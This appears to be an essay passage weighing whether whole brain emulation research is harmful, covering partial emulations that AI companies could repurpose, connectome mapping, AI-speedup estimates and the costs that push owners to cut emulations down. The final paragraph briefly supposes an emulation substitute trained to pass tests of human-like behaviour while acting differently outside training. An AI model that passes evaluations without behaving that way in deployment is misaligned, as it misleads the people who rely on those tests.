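Benson-Tilsen argued in 2026 that research towards whole brain emulation is harmful by default, even though a finished emulation could be very valuable. Some parts of the problem are much harder than others, so researchers will solve the easier parts years before the rest. In the meantime, they will have partial brain emulations, which are working models of some of the brain's mechanisms but not complete people. Such a model need not speak or look intelligent. Benson-Tilsen would count even a single simulated neuron if it stayed accurate over a long period.

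The danger comes from what other people could do with these models. Suppose a careful group emulates a mouse brain as a step towards emulating a human one. An AI company could take the simulated cortex, make enough copies to match the number of neurons in a human cortex, connect them and train the resulting system on whatever tasks it liked. That system would have neither the history nor the motives of a person. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects the research to do harm if it solves from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem, and to do good only if it solves almost all of it.

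Benson-Tilsen doubts that either of two ways around this would work. A project could keep its results secret, but it would be large and last for many years, so leaks would be likely. It could also finish sooner by using machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge, but it is easier to train a component that works than one that works the way the person's brain did. The result might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect.

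Byrnes agrees that a project to build a complete human emulation would probably do more harm than good, but makes an exception for mapping the brain's connections. A connectome mostly records what a cortex has learned and reveals little about how it learns. The cortex's structure is also fairly uniform, so small samples and decades of published studies already provide most of what a complete map would show.

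Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, and says researchers characterize about ten more each year. At that rate, characterizing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete map would help researchers find the groups behind compassion or loneliness, which could help programmers give an AI similar drives. It would be much less useful to someone who only wanted a more capable AI.

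Benson-Tilsen replies that publishing a whole connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build. Earlier AI safety researchers also said they were accepting a little extra AI progress for a large gain in safety, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the results were bad. Byrnes accepts that history but says each proposal should still be judged on its merits.

Flourish provides some evidence for both sides, though neither piece is strong until the company has results. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, the company uses connectomics to design AI systems, so at least some investors expect wiring maps to help. But its interest in cortical columns fits Byrnes's view that small samples of cortex contain most of what an AI company needs.

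Others doubt that brain research will contribute much to AI. Some of the first successful image-recognition networks borrowed ideas from the visual cortex, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from engineering. AI has advanced very quickly without new help from neuroscience. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's argument adds that programmers can already read every value inside a language model and still have no general theory of how it thinks, so recording every neuron might not produce a theory of how the brain thinks.

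A rough calculation from 2026 supports these doubts. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that $100 million of emulation research would add 7 per cent to the relevant neuroscience. Each year of AI progress would then arrive sooner by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

If we allow for a 20 per cent chance each decade that neuroscience makes a discovery worth five years of AI progress, neuroscience's share of the progress rises to 10 per cent and the estimate rises to about 2.6 days.

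These figures are for an average $100 million of funding, while Benson-Tilsen is worried about a project that comes close to success. Brain emulation has contributed little to AI so far, but it has also produced little that AI could use. The calculation is therefore a good reason not to worry much about a modest grant today, but it is less informative about a project that has just worked out how the human cortex learns.

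### The cost of staying human

The owner of a finished emulation would have a strong financial reason to make it less human. Even at its top speed, the design with 20,000 H100 processors costs $8,000 per hour of the emulation's own time, 40 times as much as an expert who charges $200 an hour. The same processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needed eight to 16 of them.

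The difference is even greater for a single piece of work. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than 10 cents. If the emulation took three hours, its memo would cost at least $24,000. The model may generate many more tokens for its reasoning than for the memo itself, which adds to the cost, but even with 1,000 times as many tokens, the model's memo would cost no more than about $90.

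An owner might hope to close the gap, because much of the emulation's computing simulates biological detail that may not matter for thinking. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does. Eight H100s can do roughly that many. The estimate suggests that a substitute needing much less computing is possible, though it doesn't show how to write the program.

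One approach is to replace the emulation's parts with trained networks, perhaps starting with the early visual areas. Chalmers's arguments for survival and for continued consciousness would not fully cover this, because both assume that each new part does exactly what the old one did. A trained network matches the old part only approximately, and mainly in situations like those in its training.

The steering system takes up less than a tenth of the brain's volume, so an owner could leave it alone and still make most of the possible savings in computation. That would keep the person's innate drives but would not protect their memories and learned values, which are mostly in the parts that take the most computation to run.

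Another approach, distillation, trains a smaller network to reproduce the output of a larger one. It would work best if the small network could learn from the activity of every simulated region. If it were trained only on the person's behaviour, at about 10 bits a second, ten years of experience would supply about 400 megabytes of data, which would cost $700 million to generate. The emulation takes up 3.4 petabytes, more than eight million times as much. Much of that detail is probably unnecessary, but nobody knows which parts could be left out.

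A distilled copy could probably learn to predict what the person would say next. Learning how the person's beliefs and loyalties change over months would be harder, because the original would have to live through those months to provide examples. Recordings could also miss rare situations. If a serious temptation arises once in 10,000 hours on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 hours of recordings contain none. The engineers could stage such situations, but only by putting a person through them to collect data.

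An owner might resist these savings because anyone who pays thousands of dollars an hour when AI is so much cheaper presumably wants a human mind in particular, perhaps for its judgement or because they trust it. But a competitor could sell a cheaper version that seemed just as human, and customers might not notice the difference. Engineers would have trained it to pass tests of human-like behaviour, so good results would be weak evidence of how it would act outside its training.
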